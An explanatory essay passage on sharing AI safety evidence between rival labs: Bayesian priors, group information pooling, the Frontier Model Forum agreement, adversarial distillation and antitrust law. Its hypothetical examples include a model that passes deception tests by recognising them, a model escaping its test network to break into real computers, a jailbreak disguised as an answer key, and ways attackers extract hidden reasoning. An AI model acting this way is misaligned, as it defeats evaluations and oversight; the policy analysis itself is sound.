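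In the last row of the table, both assistants have all the data and update correctly, but they still disagree. Starting at Beta(20, 5) is like having already seen 25 trials, which the 16 real ones cannot outweigh. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, the estimates would be 0.44 and 0.49. With a hundred times as much, they would be about half a percentage point apart, but no lab will run a three-month experiment on its largest model 1,600 times to get that much data.

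Lab B might have a good reason for starting at Beta(20, 5), such as earlier work on a related method. It could then share that work too, and Lab A could judge how relevant it was. If the starting point came from a hunch, Lab B would have nothing further to send.

Lab B's dangerous-capability result fits this scheme well because it is already a count, seven break-ins in ten attempts, although a rival would need to know something about the model and the network to use it. Lab C's failed alignment experiment fits less well because its method counts as a success on the test score but a failure outside the test.

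### When both sides see the same evidence

Aumann studied people with the same prior and different information. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins had already considered the reverse case in 1962, in which people have different priors but observe the same events. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains their theorem that if neither person rules out anything the other considers possible, their predictions about the whole future will converge as they observe more.

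A simulation in the lecture shows how slowly two priors can be reconciled. A sceptic with a Beta(1, 8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8, 1) prior watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 flips, their probabilities of heads on the next flip differ by only about one percentage point. But across all events in the infinite sequence of future flips, the largest difference between their probabilities is still 23 points, down from 99 at the start.

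Language models give some probability, however tiny, to every possible text, so assistants probably come close to meeting the theorem's condition on their predictions. The requirement of a shared stream of evidence is harder to meet, because each lab keeps its own experiments private.

*Convergence of opinions* (2023) proves a betting version of the theorem. If two forecasters' predictions don't converge, someone can discredit at least one of the forecasters by betting successfully against them. Labs could apply the idea without sharing their archives, by having their assistants predict the results of the same public experiments and keeping score. This would work best on questions that produce frequent public results, and would help little with methods that only a few labs can afford to test.

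Even unlimited shared evidence may not reconcile two priors if the assistants disagree about what the evidence means. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) studies people who see the same signals but are slightly unsure how those signals relate to the fact they care about. In the paper's example, a university president hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. A few papers there would help a candidate for promotion, but two thousand would make the president doubt that description of the journal.

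Lab C's experiment raises the same problem. Suppose that models trained with its method pass the deception test 98% of the time over many evaluations. One assistant thinks this pass rate is ten times as likely if the method makes models honest as if it teaches them to recognise the test. Another thinks it is twice as likely if the method teaches them to recognise the test as if it makes them honest. If both started at even odds, the first now puts the chance that the method makes models honest at 91%, and the second at 33%. Running the same test another thousand times won't settle their disagreement, because both already accept the 98% pass rate.

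Acemoglu and colleagues proved that, for any model in which people are certain how to read the evidence, adding some tiny amount of uncertainty about how to read it is enough to leave each person almost sure of learning the truth and almost sure that the two of them will end up disagreeing. In their main example, disagreement lasts when the probability of unusual interpretations falls off slowly, and disappears when it falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution. The two people's beliefs may also be close for a long time before they separate, so if a study finds two assistants converging after a moderate amount of shared data, it could be premature to declare them reconciled.

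A different kind of evidence can reconcile two priors when more of the same evidence can't. For example, if Lab C sent other labs its check of the model's behaviour outside the test and a description of how it ran the original test, that would do more to align their assistants' views than any number of test scores.

### Why discussion often fails to pool what people know

Labs could also have their researchers, or their assistants, talk to each other. Psychologists have studied how well groups combine information using tasks called hidden profiles. Each member knows only part of the relevant information, and the best choice becomes clear only when the group puts the parts together.

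In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the other two had four each. In some groups every member read everything, and 83% of these groups chose A. In the others, each member saw all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. Although the members together still had all eight, and had been warned that others might know things they did not, only 18% of these groups chose A.

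Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better if their members disagreed at the start, because they would have more reason to compare information. Initial disagreement made no significant difference. After the discussion, members of groups with scattered information remembered more good points about the winner, most of which every member had known beforehand.

Later work confirmed the pattern. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu and colleagues found that groups were eight times less likely to make the best choice when information was split among members than when everyone had all of it. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes largely ruled out the possibility that the students just had different tastes in candidates by giving each attribute a score and paying participants to find the best candidate.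 Their groups still did worse than they would have by guessing.

Language models have shown the same weakness. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), by Li, Naito and Shirado, introduced a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks after groups of models consistently failed the first ones they tried. *Consilience* (2026) says that groups of models reproduce many of the failures found in people. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so newer ones may fail less often.

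These experiments are a harsh test because the researchers deliberately arrange the shared information to favour the wrong answer. Published research may not mislead labs in this way, but it does in the case of Lab C's method if the literature contains a few optimistic papers on small models and the only large experiment is recorded in a private log. Researchers from three labs who met to discuss the method would all know the papers, and might spend the meeting discussing them. An assistant that could read all three labs' records would have a better chance of noticing the contrary result in the private log.

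### Whether the labs should want to agree

Agreement has a drawback if it makes every lab abandon the same idea. Suppose an established method works half the time, and each lab uses whichever method its assistant rates higher. Before any exchange, Lab B's assistant rates the new method at 0.67, so Lab B keeps testing it. After the labs pool their counts, both assistants rate it at 0.45 and both labs drop it. If its true success rate is 0.55, they won't discover their mistake, because neither lab is still testing the method. Ordinary bad luck is enough to cause this, since a method that works 55% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of succeeding seven times or fewer in 16 trials.

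The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled research communities with this problem in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). His simulated scientists repeatedly choose between two methods, learning from their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. When everyone sees all the results, an early run of bad ones can turn the whole community against the better method. When the scientists form a ring and see only their neighbours' results, some of them don't see the bad results and keep using the better method. Scientists in a ring find the better method more often, but take longer.

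Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) opens with a large 1954 study that found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, after which most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that they do. In Zollman's models, a community can protect itself from such errors by limiting communication or by including scientists with extreme priors. Lab B's assistant would have such a prior if it had started at Beta(20, 5), since it would still rate the new method at 0.66 after seeing all the data. But when a community has both limited communication and extreme priors, its members may never agree on the better method, so Zollman concluded that diversity is useful only if it is temporary.

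*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, 2017) tested how far this result extends by varying the size of the community, the number of trials per round and the difference between the two methods. Limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard, meaning few scientists, little data and almost no difference between the methods. In easier cases nearly every community found the better method, and those that communicated more found it sooner.

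Alignment research probably includes both easy and hard problems. A jailbreak is an easy case, because a rival can try the prompt on its own model, and keeping it quiet would only delay the fix. It is much harder to establish whether a training method reduces deception in the largest models. Only a few labs can run the experiment, each run is expensive, and the measurements are open to dispute. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor also found a benefit from less communication under such conditions. However, delay does more harm in safety research than in their simulated communities if labs are deploying stronger systems in the meantime.

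The models also leave out an obvious solution. Their scientists always use the method they currently think is best, but a real lab can spend part of its budget on an idea it considers unlikely to work. Labs could share all their evidence on the new method, agree that 0.45 is the best estimate, and still have one team continue testing it. They would keep the benefit of varied research without keeping anyone misinformed.

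Reconciling two priors is harder when labs share conclusions without the evidence behind them. If Lab C shared only its research lead's ranking of agendas, Lab A's assistant might propose fewer debate experiments without being able to check why debate ranked low. If Lab C instead shared the experiments behind the low ranking, the assistant might notice that they all used a weak judge and recommend trying debate again with a stronger one.

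## What the Frontier Model Forum agreement lets rivals share

Two labs with different research priors would gain most from telling each other how they ran the experiments behind those priors, how often they ran them, and what they found. The Frontier Model Forum already runs a private channel through which six rival companies exchange some safety information. Its members designed the channel mainly to warn one another about attacks on their models and about the models' dangerous capabilities. The channel may therefore not cover much of the evidence that shapes research priors.

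### How the agreement came about

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the news list in its *Publications*. The Forum is a non-profit under the US tax category for business associations. Its members fund it through fees and oversee it through a board of their representatives, according to its *Our mission*. It does not lobby.

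The founders asked the Forum to set up "trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information among companies, governments and relevant stakeholders". In Google's launch announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of founding member Anthropic, also expected it to play a vital role in "sharing research on frontier AI safety".

The Forum started modestly, briefing researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. It then spent about a year working with members' technical experts and lawyers to decide what else they could share and what legal protection they would need. All six companies signed the resulting agreement, which the Forum announced in March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement is voluntary, so a member that finds a serious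 flaw may still choose not to share it.

### The three categories

Members may share information only if it belongs to one of three categories, which the Forum has not changed since 2025.

Vulnerabilities are weaknesses or exploitable flaws that could undermine a frontier model's safety or security, or stop it from working as its developer intended. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (text or images crafted to make a model malfunction), data poisoning (planting harmful material in a model's training data), and other ways to bypass a model's safeguards.

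Threats are attempts to access a frontier model without permission or to manipulate it. A lab could tell the others who seems to be behind an attack, how it works, and what technical traces it leaves, such as the network addresses it came from.

Capabilities of concern are things a frontier model can do that might harm society on a large scale. They include helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and offensive hacking. They also include model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act without human direction, so the category covers some of the risks that alignment researchers study.

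All three categories describe dangers, and none mentions methods for making a model safe or opinions about which research is worth doing. According to the 2025 announcement, the agreement is meant for key risks to national security and public safety, such as weapons and advanced cyber threats. The announcement does not limit the agreement to those examples, so one could argue over whether it covers a model that deceives its own developers.

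### What the recipient may do with it

The agreement also restricts the company that receives the information, which may use it only for listed purposes. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* (2026), a brief from May, the Forum set out nine of these covered uses:

| Covered use | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Building better systems for spotting attacks and profiling attackers |
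| Safe model development | Changing safety training, for example by fine-tuning on synthetic data to close a known safety gap |
| Incident response | Preparing countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Designing safety and security tests, including benchmarks and red-teaming |
| Safeguards | Strengthening defences against attacks that are already known |
| Safety research | Studying responsible development, and making independent tests of models possible |
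| Safety guidance | Writing internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Watching for odd behaviour, intruders and misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing weaknesses in the company's own systems |

The entry for safety research lets a lab use a rival's jailbreak in its own research, but it does not expand what the rival may share. A lab may not share research results that fall outside all three categories, even if they would serve a covered use.

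The entry for safe model development matters for research assistants because it lets a developer train its model on what a rival shares. Suppose Lab A shares its exam-answer jailbreak. A rival could have a model write thousands of variations on the trick, pair each with a refusal, and fine-tune its own model on them. This would change the model's weights, and the experiments with false facts suggest that knowledge learned from many varied documents is hard to dislodge. The agreement therefore permits one of the most durable ways of passing knowledge to a model, as long as the purpose is to close a known safety gap.

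It is unclear from the published list whether the rival could also train its research assistant on the jailbreak. The same assistant may work on both safeguards and new products, and only the safeguards work is a covered use. Shared material that ends up in a model's weights also raises questions under confidentiality law.

### Why the Forum separates sharing from reporting

The May brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse with it. Companies share information continually, in several directions, and preferably before anything has gone wrong. In incident reporting, a company formally notifies a public authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because the law requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, and the affected company's own technical, legal and security staff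 normally lead it.

Suppose that Lab B's model escaped its sealed test network and broke into a real company's computers. Lab B's engineers would have to shut the model down and help the victim, and its lawyers might have to notify a regulator. Lab B could also use the Frontier Model Forum's channel to warn its rivals about the mistake in the test set-up, so that they could check their own. The Forum stated that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, in slides for a May 2026 workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

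The Forum keeps warnings to rivals separate from reports to regulators because company lawyers would advise researchers to say less if a warning could create a duty to report. The Forum also thinks voluntary channels suit near misses and other early signs of trouble, because a law requiring companies to report every anomaly would produce more reports than regulators could handle. But a company can withhold an embarrassing near miss from a voluntary channel.

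### The first year

In its February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum reported that members had exchanged the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and "enhanced safety protocols".

With a large repository of jailbreaks, a lab can do more than block individual prompts. It can look for what they have in common and train a filter to catch new ones. The safety protocols are more relevant to research priors because they are presumably remedies, in which case members have told one another something about what works as well as what is broken. The Forum has not explained what the protocols contain.

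The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets on how models should respond to dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose. For example, a question about how a virus spreads might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. In May the Forum said that the sharing had made members' models safer in concrete ways, but it did not describe any of the improvements.

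Outsiders cannot check much of this because the Frontier Model Forum has not published the agreement. Its standing page on the subject, *FMF Information Sharing*, has the three categories and a list of updates, but the public doesn't know how long a recipient must keep information confidential, what happens to a member that misuses it, or whether an AI model may read it.

The Forum has published no figures on this sharing, so outsiders cannot tell whether six companies contributed equally or one supplied nearly everything. It could publish the number of items in each category, the number of members that contributed, and the typical delay between a discovery and a warning without exposing any jailbreaks. No independent reviewer has assessed the channel, so the only account of its success comes from the Forum, which the companies using the channel fund and oversee.

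More recent work shows what members can agree on in public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a common way to rate jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. The rating combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A lab facing a collection of several hundred jailbreaks could use the ratings to decide which to fix first. Executives from every member except Meta praised the framework in the announcement. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. The framework would not rate Lab A's jailbreak, which concerns chemistry.

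### Labs outside the agreement

A warning shared among the Forum's six members does not reach other developers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that the Forum does not include SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, or any start-ups or smaller companies. If the members fix a jailbreak that also works on other companies' models, attackers can switch to the models that haven't been fixed.

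In its February report, the Forum said it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier labs. It also wanted to set up more channels with governments and to share tools too sensitive to publish. In May it was still working on wider participation, and it has announced no new participants since. There is no public sign of a pilot, though one could be running privately.

The risks of expansion may explain the delay. Each additional company could leak a jailbreak, and members may share less with companies they know less well. A sensible compromise would be to send outsiders what they need for their own defences and keep the fuller discussion among the six.

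In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that three of the members hoped to launch a separate standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. Its standards would cover how labs test models before release, how they report safety incidents, and which outsiders may audit them, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Common standards would make labs' test results easier to compare, but nothing in the reported plan would expand what research rivals may share.

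### Adversarial distillation

Adversarial distillation is the best public example of how the Forum's channel works under pressure. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Labs do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes adversarial when someone uses another company's model as the teacher without permission, usually by hiding who they are and breaking the terms of service.

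The attacker sends the teacher model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains the student model to produce similar ones. The most valuable answers include the teacher's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it replies. Labs usually hide the full version from users, so attackers look for ways to extract it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes attackers who ask the teacher to spell out each step of a hard problem, to correct a sample of reasoning, or to grade an answer and explain the grade. Ordinary users make the same requests, so the attacks are hard to detect.

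The Forum treats distillation as a safety problem because the student model can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. For example, the student may learn to find flaws in software without learning to refuse a criminal's request to exploit them. Labs also have a commercial reason to object, since the student may compete with the teacher at a lower price. Labs' interests coincide here as they seldom do in safety research, so the Forum is unlikely to find a much stronger case for sharing.

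Sharing information would also help labs detect distillation attacks. Many attackers buy access through proxy services, which resell frontier model access to people the labs have not approved. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* describes the result as a coordination failure that no single company can resolve. For example, if an attacker spreads 300 accounts evenly across three labs, each lab sees 100 moderately busy customers and may notice nothing odd. Together, the labs might notice that the accounts share payment details and network addresses.

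Labs could pool useful data without showing one another their customers' conversations. Just Security cites a list of such data from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank: signs that accounts are linked, the networks they connect from, their patterns of behaviour, and hashed prompts. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. Two labs that receive the same prompt will compute the same fingerprint, so they can find the match without revealing the prompt. But with an ordinary hash, changing a single word produces a different fingerprint, so a careful attacker could avoid detection by rephrasing.

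Google and OpenAI described distillation campaigns against their models on 12 February 2026, and Anthropic did the same on 23 February, the day the Forum published its brief. On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cited unnamed sources as saying that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts.

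Two months later, testimony from Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, showed how limited that cooperation was. In his written statement to a US House subcommittee, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), he asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, especially about distillation. According to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), he told the subcommittee on 4 June that the Forum had needed "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation. He also said that its members had not discussed how to counter it at all.

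His testimony is compatible with Bloomberg's report, which described information sharing to detect attacks. Detection and countermeasures carry different legal risks. If Lab A tells Lab B that a group of accounts seems to belong to one campaign, each lab can still decide for itself how to respond. If they agree to ban the same customers, hide more of their models' reasoning, or delay a release, they are jointly deciding whom to serve and what to sell, which is much closer to the conduct antitrust law exists to prevent.

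It is hard to know how much of the restraint comes from the law. Meserole runs an organisation that would benefit from clearer rules, and the Just Security article is by people who had already drafted legislation to propose on the subject. They concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. But Meserole's account is more credible because he was admitting that his own organisation had left an obvious task undone.

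Companies can also do a lot on their own. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, told the same hearing that Google had taken down a large proxy network in January. She said more than 500 groups had been using it for distillation and to hide their locations.

The stakes may be high, but the evidence is weaker than some accounts suggest. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) reprints remarks in which Meserole said that foreign models used to take 12 to 18 months to match American ones and now took four to six. About the cause, he said only that he doubted the change was unrelated to the growth of distillation. Just Security reported that he testified that distillation had helped to narrow the gap, which is slightly stronger than what he said.

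Toner (2026), a policy researcher who testified to the Senate in April, recommended broader measures such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse of their models, which would also help against other threats. She also warned that concerns about intellectual property must not become an excuse for withholding information about risks.

Sharing lists of suspicious accounts would do almost nothing to make research priors more alike. A lab's assistant could read every distillation warning shared through the Forum and still learn nothing about whether penalising deceptive answers works in large models.

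### The five sample items

The agreement clearly covers Lab A's jailbreak. Jailbreaks are the Forum's leading example of a vulnerability, and this one concerns chemistry, one of the risks the agreement names. A rival could use it to improve its filters or safety training. It would barely change the rival's research prior, because an assistant that designs safeguards would learn that disguising a question as an answer key can jailbreak a model, but little about which alignment methods are worth a year of work.

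Lab B could also share its test result, seven break-ins in ten attempts, under the agreement as a capability of concern. For the result to be useful, Lab B would have to describe the network, the tools the model had and the help the model received, but not how it trained the model. Because the agreement is voluntary, Lab B could instead withhold the result until the model's release to keep its stronger model secret. None of the first-year examples the Forum has named is a test result of this kind, so members may be sharing fewer such findings than the agreement allows.

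Lab C's failed alignment experiment is a borderline case. A model that deceives people while passing tests for deception has a weakness that compromises its safety, and the Forum's definition of a vulnerability does not require an attacker. The ability to recognise a test might also count as part of model autonomy. The May brief's general description of what companies share also includes lessons learned. However, the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities all involve someone tampering with a model or trying to get past its safeguards. Lab C has also abandoned the method, so its lawyers could reasonably call the experiment research rather than a flaw in a frontier model.

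Lab C might resolve the doubt by sharing only part of what it knows. It could warn that a large model had learned to recognise a standard deception test, without mentioning the training method that led to this. The warning would help other labs improve their tests, but it would leave out the information that is valuable for research priors. Lab A could still spend three months on the same method, because it would have no reason to connect the warning to that method.

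If Lab C shares the whole experiment, it should include the small models in which the method seemed to work and report the number of runs. The Forum's categories favour bad news, and reports of failures alone can mislead an assistant, as the earlier example with counts showed.

The agreement does not appear to cover Lab B's training recipe, because a recipe is not a flaw, a threat or a dangerous capability. The covered use for safe model development lets a lab change its own training in response to a warning, but it does not provide for rivals to share their training methods. Lab B might include a few settings if other labs needed them to reproduce a vulnerability, but these would reveal far less than the data mixture and software on which its results depend.

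The research lead's ranking of agendas, the closest of the five items to a research prior, also seems to fall outside the agreement. Lab C might be able to share some of the evidence behind it. If its debate experiments had uncovered a reliable way for one model to trick the judge, that could count as a vulnerability, and sharing it would give rivals one reason for ranking debate sixth. The conversations and hunches behind the other rankings would stay at Lab C.

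### The case for staying narrow

The Forum would reply that members share as much as they do because the agreement is so narrow. In the May brief, it argues that precise categories bring together the teams that build defences and give them information they can use. Under a vaguer mandate, it expects companies would send one another a lot of useless material, and important warnings would get lost because nobody was responsible for receiving them. Meserole made a similar case to Congress when he asked for channels that favour "signal rather than volume".

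A company gives up little by telling rivals about a jailbreak, and it can expect similar warnings in return. Sharing a training recipe, however, could help a rival build a better product. If one agreement covered both, lawyers might want to check every message for commercial secrets, and a warning that rivals could use immediately might take weeks to arrive.

The argument for a narrow agreement is convincing for jailbreaks, where speed matters and the remedy is usually clear, but the Forum has never published evidence that a broader agreement would lead members to share less. All six companies were still parties in June 2026, though that is little evidence of how much each contributes. The distillation case also shows that a narrow scope leaves some legal worries, since members hesitated over a threat that the Forum regards as serious.

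The argument is also weaker for failed safety experiments than for training recipes. A lab that has abandoned a method has less to lose by describing it, although even a failure can reveal what the lab has been researching. The Forum could test the argument by adding a trial category for safety methods that members have tried and dropped, including the number of runs. If members shared fewer jailbreaks and threat reports during the trial, the Forum would have good evidence for keeping the agreement narrow. If they did not, Lab A could learn about Lab C's experiment in time to save three months.

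## When antitrust law forbids rivals to exchange information

Even if the Forum's members added failed safety experiments to their agreement, antitrust law would still limit what they could tell one another as competitors. Such exchanges can be legal, and courts decide by considering what the companies shared, how their market works and what they did afterwards. No court appears to have ruled on safety sharing between AI labs, so lawyers have to reason from cases in the cardboard box, plasterboard and car industries.

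Officials have not settled the matter either. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that a top US official wanted to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US statute of 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court reads this as a ban on only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it unreasonably restrained competition. The Justice Department can prosecute serious violations as crimes, and injured customers or rivals can sue for three times their losses.

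A company that acts alone does not violate Section 1. If Lab C drops a training method and Lab A independently does the same, they have made no agreement. But an agreement doesn't have to be written down or even spoken. Courts can infer one from circumstances, for example when a company proposes a plan that makes sense only if its rivals follow it, and they all do. Similar behaviour alone does not prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a suit against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because each could have had its own reasons for staying out.

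A promise to exchange information is an agreement. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum have signed one, so anyone who challenged their sharing would easily meet the requirement to prove an agreement. The dispute would be about whether the sharing harmed competition.

### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Under the per se rule, courts condemn some agreements without examining their effects or considering justifications. The rule applies to price fixing, to rivals dividing up customers or territories, and to agreements to restrict output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat these agreements harshly because they are so likely to be anticompetitive.

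For most other agreements, courts apply the rule of reason, which the Supreme Court set out in three steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The defendants can then show that it also benefited competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefits with less harm.

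Suppose three labs regularly exchange results from tests of whether their unreleased models could help someone make a biological weapon, and also tell one another when each model is due for release. A customer who sued would have to show harm, such as later releases or higher prices. The labs could answer that sharing results had given customers safer models. The customer might reply that the labs could have compared their tests without sharing release dates.

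Plaintiffs seldom win under the rule of reason, but a lab's lawyers may still advise against sharing. Felstead points out that even a collaboration a court would find lawful could lead to years of litigation, with the risk of triple damages, follow-on class actions and suits by state attorneys general.

### How courts judge exchanges of information

In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the Supreme Court considered the exchange of price information among 18 companies that made about 90% of the corrugated boxes shipped from plants in the south-eastern United States. When one company asked a rival for the latest price it had charged or quoted a particular customer, the rival usually provided it, expecting the same in return. The companies had not agreed to charge the same prices, new firms were entering the market, and prices were falling.

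The Court still found a violation. The boxes were nearly identical, a few sellers dominated the market, and customers bought mainly on price. A seller who knew a rival's exact price could match it instead of guessing and perhaps undercutting it, so the exchange kept prices from falling as far as they might have.

In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), plasterboard makers had telephoned one another to check the prices they were offering particular customers. They argued that they needed to do this to comply with another law, which restricted charging different customers different prices. The Supreme Court held that this did not exempt the calls from antitrust scrutiny. But it also held that exchanging information, even about prices, is not illegal per se, because it can make a market more efficient. Whether an exchange is unlawful depends mainly on the structure of the industry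 and the nature of the information.

An influential appeals court decision, *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), applied this reasoning to pay rather than prices. Oil companies had exchanged detailed information about what they paid professional staff, and the court allowed an employee's suit against them to proceed. It considered how current and specific the information was, whether it was also available to the public, and whether the companies had met to discuss it.

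For labs, the structure of the industry is a disadvantage, since only a few companies train the most advanced models. The nature of the information is easier to change:

- **How strategic it is.** A launch date or a budget helps a rival decide how hard to compete. The wording of a jailbreak does not.
- **How recent it is.** A rival can do less with the results of a project that ended two years ago than with next quarter's plans.
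- **How aggregated it is.** An average across many companies reveals less about any one of them than a set of individual figures.

Aggregating results need not make them less useful for setting research priors. In the earlier example with counts, an intermediary could have given both labs only the combined successes and failures, and their assistants would still have reached the same estimate. With only two labs, each could work out the other's results by subtracting its own from the total, but this would be much harder with six. However, totals leave out how each lab ran its experiments, which an assistant needs to know when the results depend on the set-up.

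### Launch dates and research plans

Rivals often compete hardest when they don't know what the others will do next. Suppose Lab A is considering a price cut in June because it fears that Lab B will soon release a better model. If Lab B privately tells Lab A that it won't release anything before October, Lab A can keep its price high all summer. Lab A's customers then pay more because of the conversation, even though neither company promised anything.

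Exchanging research plans can have the same effect over a longer period. Two labs may each be spending heavily to stop reward hacking because corporate customers will prefer whichever model games its tasks less. If each learns that the other has given up on the problem, both can cut their spending without fear of losing those customers. Their products then improve more slowly, even though the labs never discussed prices or release dates.

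This concern is stronger for some kinds of alignment research than for others. Labs compete less over research on catastrophic risk than over everyday reliability, so discussing that research would harm competition less. But some techniques, such as scalable oversight, help with both, and calling them safety research would not remove the antitrust risk.

Disclosure may also strengthen competition. If Lab C reveals that a method failed, Lab A can spend three months on something more promising, wasting less money and perhaps finding a better method. The same disclosure is more worrying if the two labs then agree that neither will work on the problem.

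### Why safety is a weak defence

A professional society of engineers prohibited its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not defend their rule by arguing that competition was bad for the public in their profession.

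The Court took a similar view of Indiana dentists who had agreed not to give insurers their patients' X-rays. The dentists said that insurers might misread the X-rays and refuse to pay for treatment patients needed. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Court held that the dentists could not justify jointly withholding information customers wanted by arguing that customers would use it badly.

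The engineers' case leaves open a narrower safety argument. A lab could argue that sharing jailbreaks improves each company's model, which benefits its customers and therefore competition. It would find it much harder to argue that customers should get fewer or later models because competition itself is dangerous. Research on catastrophic risk doesn't fit neatly into either argument, since many of the people it protects never buy a model.

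Lawyers disagree about how much cooperation on safety this allows. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, polled unnamed antitrust experts. One thought the engineers' case arguably stops agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Another thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. One example is *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), in which makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with people who would vote against approving plastic conduit.

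Felstead suggests that a court might treat AI more leniently because the possible harms are catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not customers. The argument is reasonable, but a lab would take a considerable risk by relying on it before any court had accepted it.

### Two cases about cleaner cars

Carmakers have twice been accused of cooperating on pollution control to slow it down. These cases are closer to AI safety than the price cases are, because the companies were working on technology that benefited the public but that many customers would not have paid extra for.

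In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The companies had been working together on pollution controls since the 1950s, and under a 1955 agreement they shared patents on the technology royalty-free. A company that invented a better device could therefore expect its rivals to have it too, which reduced the reward for being first.

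The department alleged that the companies had also agreed not to compete in developing or installing the devices. According to its complaint, they delayed fitting one device nationwide until the 1963 models. They also told California that they could not install exhaust controls before the 1967 models, but installed their own on the 1966 models after the state approved devices made by independent suppliers.

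The companies settled before trial in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement prohibited them from conspiring to hold back pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about applied research on the devices. They also had to give outsiders royalty-free licenses to the patents covered by their agreement. They could still exchange basic research, such as work on the chemistry of exhaust gases, and each could continue to develop its own devices.

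That distinction is hard to apply to AI labs. A study of how models come to recognise tests might count as basic research, while a training method that prevents deception in a commercial model looks applied. Lab C's failed experiment has elements of both. The settlement does not make exchanges of applied research illegal for anyone else, because it bound only the companies that signed it and its restrictions were a remedy for an alleged conspiracy.

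The European case ended in July 2021, when the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel. All three companies admitted their involvement.

Their diesel cars reduced nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more of it made the exhaust cleaner, but the car then needed a larger tank or more frequent refills. From 2009 to 2014, the companies discussed the technology at regular technical meetings. They agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue an average car would use.

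The companies could have made cars that were cleaner than the law required. Agreeing on these figures made each company more confident that the others would not do much better than the legal minimum. The Commission treated this as a cartel even though the companies had not fixed prices or divided up customers. It had never before found a cartel based only on limiting technical development, so it reduced the fines by 20%.

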